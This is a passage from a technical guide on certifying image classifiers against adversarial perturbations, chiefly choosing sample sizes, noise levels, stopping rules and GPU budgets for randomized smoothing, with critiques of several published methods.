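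When retraining is possible, adversarial training may be enough for a small network. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way, BICCOS verified 48.5% of the test images at a radius of 2/255, where the upper limit was 50%. On a larger one, clipping and BICCOS together verified 51.5% out of a possible 65%, leaving 13.5% of the images undecided. Certified training makes more sense as networks grow beyond that size, if the application can tolerate more errors on ordinary inputs. It is best to settle the radius first, because a network trained for a larger radius than the application needs loses accuracy unnecessarily.

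## Choosing the number of samples for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing only runs the network, so width, depth and unstable neurons matter only if they change how long a forward pass takes. The amount of computation also depends on the number of noisy copies, which the user chooses. A sensible number depends on the radius the user needs, the amount of noise, and how often the noise changes the base classifier's prediction.

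### The smoothing theorem

Smoothing adds a separate random amount to every value of the input, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the base classifier is most likely to return on such a noisy copy. Let p be a guaranteed lower limit on that class's probability. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 size below

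R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 90% of the noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.64.

The theorem works because a small perturbation barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. As Li and colleagues explain, the clouds before and after the perturbation overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. To find out how much it can change, Cohen's team looked for the base classifier whose vote would shift fastest. It turned out to be one that divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If the winning class has a share p of the noise, this boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input. A perturbation of size r towards the boundary leaves the class with a share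 of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The winning share stays above one half until the input reaches the boundary. In the example with σ = 0.5, a perturbation of 0.3 can't reduce a 90% winning share below 75%.

R is the largest radius that p alone can guarantee, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond it. A real network may be much more robust than that. Cohen's team constructed a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, although the radius the theorem certifies can be made arbitrarily close to zero. More samples don't help in such a case because they only improve the estimate of p.

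### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program has to estimate it:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and pick the class with the most votes.
2. Draw n new copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit p that exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α, usually 0.001.
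4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The sample in step 1 can be small because a wrong guess rarely leads to a false certificate. Under the noise, the classifier returns any class other than the true winner with probability at most one half, so the program almost always abstains when it tests a wrong guess on the large sample.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the class got k of the n votes, the bound is the smallest true probability p at which k or more votes would occur with a probability above α. Suppose a class gets 80 votes out of 100 and α is 0.001. If its true probability were 0.65, it would get 80 or more votes in about one of every thousand sets of 100 samples, so the bound is about 0.65 and the radius is 0.39σ. Using the observed 80% directly would give a radius of 0.84σ, but the observed share overestimates the true probability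 about half the time.

Using 100,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001 is still standard practice, according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024). *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same radius formula to a system that recognises re-uploaded images. It certifies that a match survives any perturbation of the uploaded copy up to an L2 size of about 0.3.

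Cohen's team needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, or about 1.1 milliseconds per noisy copy. A newer GPU lowers the time per copy but not the number of copies.

### The most that n samples can certify

The best possible outcome is that all n copies get the same answer. If the class has probability p, this happens with probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value at which pⁿ equals α, so

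p = α^(1/n), and the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.001, along with the radius when only 99% or 80% of the votes agree.

| Noisy copies | All votes agree | 99% agree | 80% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ | 0.39σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ | 0.70σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ | 0.80σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ | 0.83σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.31σ | 0.84σ |
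| Limit for ever larger n | none | 2.33σ | 0.84σ |

The ceiling on the certified radius explains some of the zeros in published results. With σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, Cohen's team certified 25% of the images at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, they certified 29% at 1.5 and none at 2.0. With 100,000 samples, the ceiling is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5, so the program couldn't have certified any image at the larger radius in either experiment, however robust the classifier was.

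Solving the formula for n gives the smallest sample that can certify a radius R:

n ≥ ln α / ln Φ(R/σ)

| Radius | Fewest copies, if all votes agree | Time at 1.1 ms per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 0.04 seconds |
| 2σ | 301 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3σ | 5,114 | 6 seconds |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5σ | 24 million | 7 hours |

Cohen and colleagues mention roughly 100,000 samples for a radius of 4σ, but the formula requires more than twice as many. The number rises steeply with the radius because the normal distribution has thin tails. A radius of 5σ requires proof that the base classifier gives a different answer on fewer than three in ten million noisy copies, which takes tens of millions of samples.

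A better statistical bound hardly raises the ceiling on the certified radius. Voráček notes that Clopper–Pearson is the tightest bound that depends only on the votes, but that it is too conservative when p is close to 1. Voráček's alternative also uses a random number w between 0 and 1, which makes the error probability exactly α. If all votes agree, the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n). With 100,000 samples and w = 0.5, this raises the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

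### When the votes are divided

On an input where noise often changes the answer, extra samples soon add little to the certified radius. If the class's true probability is 0.8, the radius can't exceed 0.84σ with any number of samples. A thousand samples typically give 0.70σ and 100,000 give 0.83σ, so a hundredfold increase in computation increases the radius by less than a fifth.

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, give an approximation for the typical radius when the true probability is p:

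R ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p − z√(p(1 − p)/n))

For α = 0.001, z is 3.09. With 1,000 copies, the formula gives 0.71σ, slightly more than the exact bound. The square-root term is the reduction due to finite sampling, and using a hundred times as many copies only shrinks it to a tenth. Seferis and colleagues report that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduces the radius by about 20%. The reduction is larger when the votes are nearly unanimous. If all votes agree, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 lowers the radius by 35%.

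Many users need only one fixed radius r, which is certified if the lower bound on p reaches Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, this threshold is 97.7%. If all the votes agree, 301 samples are enough. If 1% of the votes go to other classes, about 1,200 are needed, and at 2%, roughly 27,000. If the true share of other classes is 2.3% or more, no number of samples is enough. Most of the computation therefore goes to inputs close to the threshold.

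Setting the approximation equal to the threshold gives a planning formula:

n ≈ z²p(1 − p)/(p − Φ(r/σ))²

With this n, about half of the runs will fall just short. Doubling the number of samples raises the chance of success to about 90%. The formula gives too few samples when the votes are nearly unanimous. When 1% of the votes go to other classes, it gives about 580 instead of 1,200.

Divided votes can also make the simple radius formula wasteful. It counts all the other classes as a single rival, so it certifies nothing if the top class has half of the noise or less, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out. The full theorem by Cohen and colleagues uses a lower limit p_A for the top class and an upper limit p_B for the runner-up:

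R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If the top class gets 45% of the noisy samples and the runner-up gets 10%, using both probabilities gives a radius of 0.58σ, while the simple formula gives none. The user has to split the error probability between the limits on the two classes, but this usually makes little difference. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 1, Voráček found that using both limits raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 without any extra samples. Cohen's team chose the simple formula because the remaining votes mostly go to a single runner-up, in which case both methods give nearly the same radius.

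### Raising the noise instead of the sample size

A user who reaches the ceiling on the radius can increase σ, because the radius grows in proportion to it. A radius of 1.0 is 4σ at σ = 0.25 and needs at least 218,000 samples, but at σ = 0.5 it is only 2σ and may need no more than 301. But more noise makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 57%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 46%.

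Cohen's team tried noise levels (σ) of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on ImageNet, and the best level for radii (r) of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 was always half the radius. That makes σ = r/2 a reasonable starting point. A higher level can lower ordinary accuracy without raising certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 22% with both σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, but ordinary accuracy was 66% with σ = 0.5 and 47% with σ = 1.0.

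It is best to choose σ early, because changing it usually means retraining the base classifier. An ordinary network is not trained on images with this much noise and tends to misclassify them. Cohen's team trained a separate network on noisy images for each σ, which took about three days on four GPUs for ImageNet. Certified accuracy fell when the noise in training differed from the noise in the vote, and too little noise in training seemed to be worse than too much. The number of samples can change at any time without retraining the network.

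### Answering without a certificate

Prediction needs far fewer samples than certification because the program only has to identify the most common class, not measure the size of its majority. Cohen and colleagues' procedure compares the two classes with the most votes and tests whether their counts could have come from a fair coin. If 100 noisy copies of the input split 67 to 33, the procedure can return an answer at an error probability of 0.001. The same 67 votes would certify a radius of only about 0.03σ.

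With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, using 100 noisy copies of each image gave the right answer for 65% of the images, and using 10,000 gave it for 69%. With the larger sample, abstentions fell by 11 percentage points, while wrong answers rose by seven points and right answers by four. For predictions without a certificate, 100 copies are therefore often enough.

The certificate concerns the vote over infinitely many copies, though, while the program predicts from a finite sample. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can't change the true winner, but it may bring the vote so close to a tie that the program abstains when the sample is small. If the certified radius is σ and the attacker uses half of it, the winning class's share of the vote may fall as low as Φ(0.5), or 69%. With that share, two classes and 100 copies, the program would answer only about seven times in ten. An operator who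 needs an answer as well as a guarantee should therefore certify a larger radius than the attack the system has to withstand, or use more copies for predictions.

### What the error probability means over many inputs

An error probability of 0.001 means that, before the procedure draws the noise, it has at most a 0.001 chance of issuing a false certificate for a given input. This isn't the probability that a certificate already issued is false. Because the limit applies to each input separately, false certificates can add up over many inputs.

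Cohen and colleagues give a correction that turns the share of test images certified into a lower limit on the true certified accuracy. If the program certifies 49% of 500 images, the true figure for those images is at least 48%, with 99.9% confidence. The correction covers only the randomness of the votes. The choice of images matters more, since a different random set of 500 could easily shift the result by four percentage points.

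Some users need every certificate in a batch to be valid. To limit the chance of even one false certificate among 10,000 to 0.001, it is enough to compute each one with α = 0.001/10,000, or one in ten million. The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically as α shrinks, so if all votes agree, certifying the same radius takes 2.3 times as many samples as at α = 0.001. If the number of samples stays at 100,000, the largest radius that can be certified falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

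Repeated attempts on the same input also raise the chance of a false certificate. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing one and the program draws new noise each time, an attacker who submits the same input 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate.

### Mistakes that void a certificate

The guarantee holds only if the user follows the procedure exactly. Several shortcuts produce numbers that look like certificates, but the stated error probability no longer applies to them.

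Using the same sample to pick the class and to estimate its probability tends to overstate that probability, because the class with the most votes is partly there by luck. If two classes each have a probability of exactly one half under the noise, either could get a lucky majority, and the chance of a false certificate can double from 0.1% to 0.2%. Seferis and colleagues describe the procedure with a single sample. This saves little, since the 100 copies used to pick the class are only 0.1% of the total. Adding those 100 votes to the large sample is also wrong, because they helped pick the class.

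**Choosing n after seeing the votes.** Suppose the votes from 100,000 copies fall just short of the threshold and the user draws 100,000 more. Voráček points out that the first test has already used the whole error probability α, leaving none for a second. Testing the votes four times, each at α = 0.001, can raise the chance of error to 0.4%, because a lucky run of votes in any test can lift the bound over the threshold on an input that isn't robust. One valid solution is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide α between them. With four tests, the ceiling on the certified radius for 100,000 samples falls only from 3.81σ to 3.77σ. Other bounds stay valid at every sample size, so the user can stop early.

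Repeating the procedure with new noise and reporting the largest radius has the same effect as extra looks. Trying several values of σ on an input and keeping the best result is worse, because each σ defines a different smoothed classifier. The theorem assumes the same σ for the original and the perturbed input. If the program picks σ separately for each input, an attacker's perturbation may change the choice, and the certificate doesn't cover that change.

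Adding the noise at the wrong point can make a certified radius look larger than it is. Most image classifiers first standardise their input by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet. Cohen's team added the noise before this step, so their radii refer to the original pixel values. If a program adds the noise afterwards, the radius is in standardised units, and a reported radius of 1.0 equals only about 0.22 on the original scale.

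## Fitting the samples into GPU memory and a time limit

Smoothing one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes 100,000 times the computation of an ordinary prediction, but not 100,000 times the memory, because the copies don't all have to be in memory at once. The program can run them in batches and discard each batch after counting its votes. Memory becomes a problem mainly when each copy is large or when many GPUs have to share the work to meet a deadline.

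### Memory and time for one input

Suppose the network's weights take up W bytes, each copy needs a bytes while the network processes it, and the program runs b copies at once. For n copies in total,

peak memory = W + b · a

time = (n/b) · t(b)

where t(b) is the time for one batch of b copies. The total n appears only in the formula for time. A program that runs the copies one by one needs no more memory than an ordinary prediction.

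This works because the statistical test uses only vote counts. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard sampling routine, which runs the noisy inputs through the network and returns one number per class. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, these counts take a few kilobytes, whether they record a hundred votes or a million.

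An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, or 0.6 MB in 32-bit numbers. Loading 100,000 noisy copies at once would take 60 GB, but a batch of 400 takes 0.24 GB. The activations, the outputs of the network's layers, take more. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer classifier that Cohen and colleagues used for ImageNet, the largest layers output about 800,000 values per image, or 3.2 MB. The program can discard a layer's output once later layers no longer need it, so it holds at most roughly three arrays of that size at once. With the input, this makes about 10 MB per copy. The weights, which all copies in the batch share, add 0.1 GB in total.

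| Copies at once | Inputs alone | Inputs, activations and weights | Batches for 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 MB | 0.1 GB | 100,000 |
| 100 | 0.06 GB | 1.1 GB | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0.24 GB | 4 GB | 250 |
| 2,000 | 1.2 GB | 20 GB | 50 |
| 100,000 | 60 GB | 1,000 GB | 1 |

The estimate of 10 MB holds only if the program turns off gradient tracking. Otherwise it stores every layer's output for computing gradients, and each copy takes several times as much memory. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, must also be in evaluation mode. In training mode it uses averages over the current batch, so each copy's vote depends on the other copies and the statistical test is no longer valid. Switching to 16-bit numbers halves the memory, but the 16-bit network then becomes the base classifier, so the operator has to use it for answers as well as certificates.

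Some variants of smoothing need the outputs themselves. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) smooth models that make numerical predictions, such as the path of another car. Their program groups the predictions into clusters, drops the outliers in each and averages the rest, so it has to keep every prediction. Each path in their driving experiment consists of 40 numbers, so 100,000 paths would take only 16 MB. Figueiredo and colleagues identify repeated runs of the network as the main computational burden, which may be prohibitive for large networks.

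### Answering before a deadline

Larger batches save time only until the GPU is fully used, after which doubling the batch doubles its running time. On the RTX 2080 Ti that Cohen and colleagues used, the time per copy fell only from 1.5 milliseconds for 100 copies to about 1.1 milliseconds for 100,000.

At 1.1 milliseconds per copy, one such card can run about 900 copies in a second. Those copies would take up about 9 GB even in a single batch. A larger batch might fit in memory but would take more than a second, so for a classifier of this size, a one-second limit restricts the number of copies more than memory does.

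Running all 100,000 copies within a second takes about 110 cards. The work is easy to split because the copies don't depend on each other and the cards only have to add up their vote counts at the end. But total memory use rises, because each card holds its own copy of the weights and its own batch. With batches of 100, the 110 cards together use about 120 GB, while a single card running batches of 400 uses 4 GB and finishes in just under two minutes.

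Steady traffic can also require several cards, even without a deadline. If ten images arrive per second and each needs 1,000 copies, the system has to complete 10,000 forward passes per second, which keeps 11 cards busy. A batch can mix copies of different images, so short jobs needn't leave a card underused.

### Adding a denoiser

The time and memory per copy depend on the base classifier, and some of the best smoothing results use a very large one. Cohen's team trained a new classifier for each noise level. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead kept an existing classifier unchanged and put a denoiser, a network trained to remove the noise, in front of it. The two together count as the base classifier, so the certificate holds for the pair. This is useful for someone who can't retrain the classifier or can only use it through a paid service, although a paid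 service charges for every noisy copy.

On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, the denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%. That is below the 49% that Cohen's team reached by training on noisy images.

A denoiser can have few weights and still be slow. DnCNN, the design used in *Denoised Smoothing*, has 17 layers of 64 channels in its standard form and about 560,000 weights, which take 2 MB. But it works at full resolution, so it applies almost every weight at each of the 50,176 pixel positions. This takes 28 billion multiplications per copy, about seven times as many as ResNet-50 uses to classify the result. A single layer's output takes 13 MB, four times as much as the largest layer output in ResNet-50.

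Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, so they are trained to handle every noise level. The program finds the step at which the noise matches σ, and the model estimates the clean picture directly from there. Each copy therefore needs one pass through the diffusion model and one through the classifier. Running all the remaining steps would take many more passes, and it gave worse results because the model tends to add false details that cause classification errors.

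Smoothing with a pretrained diffusion model of 552 million parameters and a pretrained classifier of 305 million certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. This approach also avoids retraining for each σ, but the weights take 3.4 GB in 32-bit numbers instead of 0.1 GB. The activations grow even more. The diffusion model's first layers have 256 channels at 256 × 256 pixels, so one layer's output takes 67 MB per copy, and a batch of 400 would need 27 GB for that layer alone. Smoothing can therefore strain GPU memory when the network is this large. Using a smaller batch solves the problem, and the total number of samples still doesn't affect memory use.

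### Why most evaluations use 1,000 images or fewer

Researchers who report certified accuracy have no deadline per image, but each image they test adds to the total computing time. Voráček calls 500 images standard practice and takes every twentieth picture of the CIFAR-10 test set. The table shows how long larger sets of test images would take on ImageNet at 110 seconds per image. The last column gives the 95% margin of error due to the limited number of images, for a certified accuracy near 50%.

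| Images | Time on one card | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 hours | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | 31 hours | ±3.1 |
| 10,000 | 13 days | ±1.0 |
| 50,000 | 64 days | ±0.4 |

Going from 1,000 images to all 50,000 takes fifty times as much computation and makes the result about seven times as precise. Most papers also compare several noise levels and training methods, and each combination needs its own run. Testing every combination of three noise levels and four training methods on the full validation set would take two years on one GPU.

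Small samples of images are enough to distinguish 71% from 49%, but they are poor evidence for a gain of one or two points. Comparing both methods on the same images helps, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

### Giving up early

The simplest way to save computation is to keep the same statistical test but stop sampling once the certificate is out of reach. Suppose the user wants a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, which requires the model to predict the winning class under at least 97.7% of the noise, and plans to test 100,000 noisy copies. The certificate is out of reach once the model has assigned about 2,130 copies to other classes. If it assigns 30% of copies to other classes, the program can stop after roughly 7,000 copies.

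Stopping early to refuse a certificate cannot produce a false certificate. The program still grants certificates only after counting all the samples, so the stated error probability holds.

Seferis and colleagues offer a way to detect early that an input will not reach the required radius. The user inverts their approximation for the typical radius to estimate the winning class's true share from the votes so far, then computes the radius that an unlimited sample would give. If 900 of the first 1,000 copies agree, that limit is about 1.28σ. It stays below 1.5σ even with a generous allowance for sampling error, so a user who needs 1.5σ can stop after 1% of the planned copies.

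### Stopping as soon as the certificate is proved

Stopping early to grant a certificate raises the problem of repeated looks described in the previous section. Voráček solves it with confidence sequences, which give a bound after every vote, with at most an α chance that any of these bounds is wrong.

One construction checks the votes only when the number of copies has doubled, and divides α unevenly among the checks. The check at 2 copies gets α/2, the one at 4 gets α/6, the one at 8 gets α/12, and so on. These shares never add up to more than α, however long the sampling continues. They also shrink slowly, so the check at 131,072 copies still gets α/306. This division makes the bounds a little wider, but the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

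The other construction is a betting game that tests whether the winning class's true share could be as low as p. An imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets on every vote, at odds that would be fair if the share were exactly p. In a fair game, the chance of turning one coin into 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, no matter how long the game lasts. The program can therefore rule out p with α = 0.001 as soon as the gambler reaches 1,000 coins. The gambler splits each stake between the two outcomes according to the votes so far, adding half a vote to each side so that one vote can never lose the whole stake.

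To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, the model must predict the class on noisy copies of the input with a probability of at least 69.1%. If every copy votes for the class, the betting test reaches its threshold of 1,000 coins after 25 copies. A test with a fixed sample size would have needed 19, so being able to stop at any time takes six more copies in this case.

Voráček measured the average number of copies the methods needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image could be certified at a given radius, with σ = 1. The comparison method, from Horváth's group, tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and then 120,000 copies, and gives each attempt a quarter of α.

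| Radius | Betting | Growing intervals between looks | Four fixed stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 531 | 635 | 1,976 |
| 1.25 | 2,169 | 2,557 | 3,593 |
| 2.0 | 2,130 | 2,670 | 4,623 |

Betting used between 46 and 188 times fewer copies than the usual 100,000, and took at most 0.17 seconds per image. The guarantee for each input is unchanged. The average number of copies depends heavily on the network, though. When Voráček retrained the same design and repeated the test, the average at a radius of 0.5 rose from 531 to 2,206. All these figures are for small images, and ImageNet classifiers may behave differently.

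The saving comes from asking a yes-or-no question about one radius. Most images are far from the threshold and need far fewer than 100,000 copies. In one of Voráček's examples, the winning class's true share is 50% and the threshold is 40%. With only 1,000 copies, the chance that the estimated share falls on the wrong side of the threshold is about two in a billion. A user who wants to measure the radius precisely saves nothing, because estimating the winning class's share to within an interval 0.01 wide took about 200,000 copies on average, twice the usual number.

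The program can keep sampling almost indefinitely on images close to the threshold, so it needs a cap, and a time limit works well. If time runs out before the program proves the certificate, it issues none. The error probability still holds because the bounds are valid at every sample size.

A confidence sequence lowers the average number of copies, but a deadline limits the maximum. To certify a radius of 2σ with unanimous votes, a fixed test needs 301 copies and a confidence sequence based on betting needs 459. If there is only time for 400, only the fixed test can certify the image at that radius.

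### Giving each input its own budget

For users who want the radius itself, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose the sample size separately for each image. The user sets how much radius may be lost compared with the full sample, say 0.05. Before seeing any images, the program computes a table of the smallest sample size that keeps the loss below this limit for each possible share of the winning class. It then runs a small pilot sample on the image, estimates a range for the share, and looks up the largest sample size in the table for that range.

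When the goal is to measure the radius, the most copies go to images with nearly unanimous votes, on which the classifier is most stable. Extra copies hardly increase the radius when the votes are divided, as the previous section showed. A yes-or-no question instead needs the most copies for images near the threshold, wherever that is.

On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues cut a run of 962 minutes on one RTX 2080 Ti to about 300 minutes with a permitted loss of 0.05, and to about 200 with a loss of 0.1. Reducing the number of copies uniformly for every image did worse. At σ = 1 and about 250 minutes, it reached an average certified radius of 0.917, compared with 0.958 for their method.

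Their published procedure counts the pilot votes again in the final sample, even though those votes already determined the sample size and helped pick the class. This flaw is easy to fix. The final count should use only new copies, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Reusing samples after a change to the model

Operators often modify a network after certifying it, for example by rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it runs faster. The old certificates don't cover the new network, and certifying a whole test set again may take days. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates how often the two networks disagree on noisy copies of an image. If the old network assigns the winning class to at least a share p of the copies, and the two networks disagree on at most a share d, the new network assigns that class to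 at least a share p − d.

This takes fewer copies because a share close to zero is easy to bound. Suppose the old certificate established p = 0.98, and the two networks agree on all 1,000 copies. With an error probability of 0.0005 for this step, d is at most 0.0076. The new network's share is then at least 0.972, and the certified radius falls only from 2.05σ to 1.92σ. The two error probabilities add up, so the old certificate must also have used 0.0005 to keep the total at 0.001.

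Ugare and colleagues report that certification ran up to three times as fast as starting from scratch. To avoid running the old network again, the program has to store that network's answer to each noisy copy and the random seed that recreates the noise. This takes more memory than storing a vote count, but the answers for 100,000 copies take only about 0.2 MB. The method helps with a fixed test set but not with a new photograph, which has no earlier certificate to build on.

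### Predicting the vote with a second network

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy copies at query time with one forward pass through a second network, the surrogate. To train the surrogate, the method first runs the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and records how the votes divide among the classes. The surrogate then learns to predict this division from the clean image. It starts as a copy of the base classifier, and training changes only its final part.

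The surrogate can overestimate the winning class's share, so the method subtracts a safety margin δ from the predicted share q. To set δ, it compares q with a lower bound from real votes on a set of images kept aside for this purpose, and chooses a value large enough to cover the overestimate on most of them. The reported radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), which is 1.04σ when q = 0.95 and δ = 0.1.

Preparing the surrogate for CIFAR-10 takes about 500 million forward passes, as many as certifying 50,000 queries with 10,000 copies each. Compared with sampling methods that adapt to the input and average 2,400 to 2,800 copies, the surrogate requires less computation overall after roughly 180,000 to 210,000 queries. Compared with Voráček's betting method, which Park and colleagues did not test and which uses around 2,000 copies for a single radius, it would take about 250,000 queries. Their early-stopping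 comparison applies a fixed-sample bound at a stopping point chosen from the votes, which a confidence sequence is meant to avoid. They also did not try full-size ImageNet, where preparation on the 1.28 million training images would take 12.8 billion passes, or more than five months on one card at 1.1 milliseconds per pass.

Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of error for each input, but the surrogate's guarantee is only an average over inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration images. The resulting radius may therefore not count as a certificate in the same sense. In the main experiments, the permitted failure rate is 25%, so the surrogate may overstate the winning share, and therefore the radius, on up to a quarter of the inputs. Park and colleagues also allowed the sampling methods in their comparison a 25% error probability, which is 250 times the usual level.

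A stricter failure rate requires a larger offset, which limits the radius. Even if the surrogate predicts a unanimous vote, the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ).

| Dataset | δ at 25% | Largest possible radius | δ at 1% | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.00 | above 2.5σ | 0.28 | 0.58σ |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 2.05σ | 0.40 | 0.25σ |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.99σ | 0.76 | none |
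| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 1.28σ | 0.66 | none |

At a failure rate of 1%, which is still ten times the usual limit, the surrogate can't give any positive radius on the two harder datasets.

The reported certified accuracy doesn't reflect this. Park and colleagues define it, at radius zero, as the share of images that the surrogate classifies correctly and for which q − δ is above one half. With δ = 0.76, no image can meet that condition. But they report the same 33.91% for CIFAR-100 at every failure rate from 25% down to 1%, which appears to be the surrogate's ordinary accuracy. Their main result, that the method comes within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy from sampling, is therefore weak evidence about certificates.

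Attackers cause two further problems. The average guarantee assumes that queries resemble the calibration images, but an attacker can look for unusual inputs on which the surrogate is overconfident. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, whose answer stays constant within the radius, but the deployed system answers with the surrogate. Because the surrogate is an ordinary network, perturbing the image can change its answer even when the smoothed classifier's vote is unchanged.

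The surrogate's radius is therefore a prediction of a certified radius, calibrated for ordinary inputs. The surrogate can still save work in a system that issues real certificates by picking the class to test, suggesting a sample size, or skipping images that have little chance of being certified. The program then draws noise and counts votes for the remaining images. None of the surrogate's choices depends on that noise, so the usual guarantee holds for every certificate the program issues.

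### From a deadline to a batch size

The steps below assume the user has already chosen a radius and a noise level. The example uses ResNet-50 on one RTX 2080 Ti, with a time limit of half a second.

1. Compute the number of copies the radius requires with the formulas in the previous section. A radius of 2σ needs 301 copies if all votes agree, and about 1,200 if 1% of them go to other classes.
2. Run the model on 50 copies and then on 100, and record the peak memory of each run. The difference divided by 50 is the memory per copy, a, and what remains after subtracting 50a from the first peak is W. Leave about a tenth of the card free. The largest batch that fits is the remaining memory minus W, divided by a.
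3. Time batches of 25, 50, 100, 200 and so on up to that limit. Choose the smallest batch beyond which the time per copy hardly falls. Larger ones only use more memory and give the program fewer chances to stop early.
4. Work out how many copies fit into the deadline. In the example, the 100 copies that pick the class take 0.15 seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds are enough for about 320 more, so the card can certify 2σ only if the vote is unanimous.
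5. If that isn't enough, divide the required number by the number that fits to get the number of cards. Allowing for 1% of dissenting votes in the example takes about four. The alternatives are a smaller radius, or more noise and a less accurate classifier.
6. Choose the stopping rule before looking at any votes. If the deadline barely leaves time for the required copies, use a fixed sample and stop early only to refuse a certificate. If it leaves time for several times as many, use a confidence sequence with the deadline as its cap.
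7. Multiply the average number of copies per query by the number of queries per second, and check that the cards can keep up. Queries that wait in a queue use up part of their half second before the first copy runs.
8. Try the settings on a few hundred typical inputs and record how many end without a certificate. All of these go to the fallback. If that is a human reviewer, the reviewer's time may turn out to be a tighter limit than the GPU's.

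## Certifying high-resolution images and language models

Adding GPUs makes a smoothing certificate faster to compute, but it doesn't help the base classifier recognise very noisy images. For large photographs, the classifier's accuracy on noisy images is what limits certification against small changes to every pixel. Language models are hard to certify because verifiers can't easily bound their attention layers and because attackers change whole words, which alters the input much more than a slight change in brightness does.

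### From an L-infinity limit to an L2 radius

The smoothing theorem gives an L2 radius, but many applications use an L-infinity limit, such as 8/255 for each colour value. If each of an image's d values changes by at most ε, the L2 size of the change can reach ε√d, so a smoothing certificate must have at least that radius to cover all such changes. At 8/255, the required radius is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values.

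With 100,000 copies, the certified radius can't exceed 3.81σ. A radius of 12.2 therefore requires a noise standard deviation σ of at least 3.2 on pixels scaled to 0–1, more than three times the range from black to white. For CIFAR-10, a σ of 0.46 is enough. The table converts the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues in the other direction.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Brightness levels by which every value can change at once |
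|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 2.0 |

Changing every value by one level, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, already has an L2 size of 1.5.

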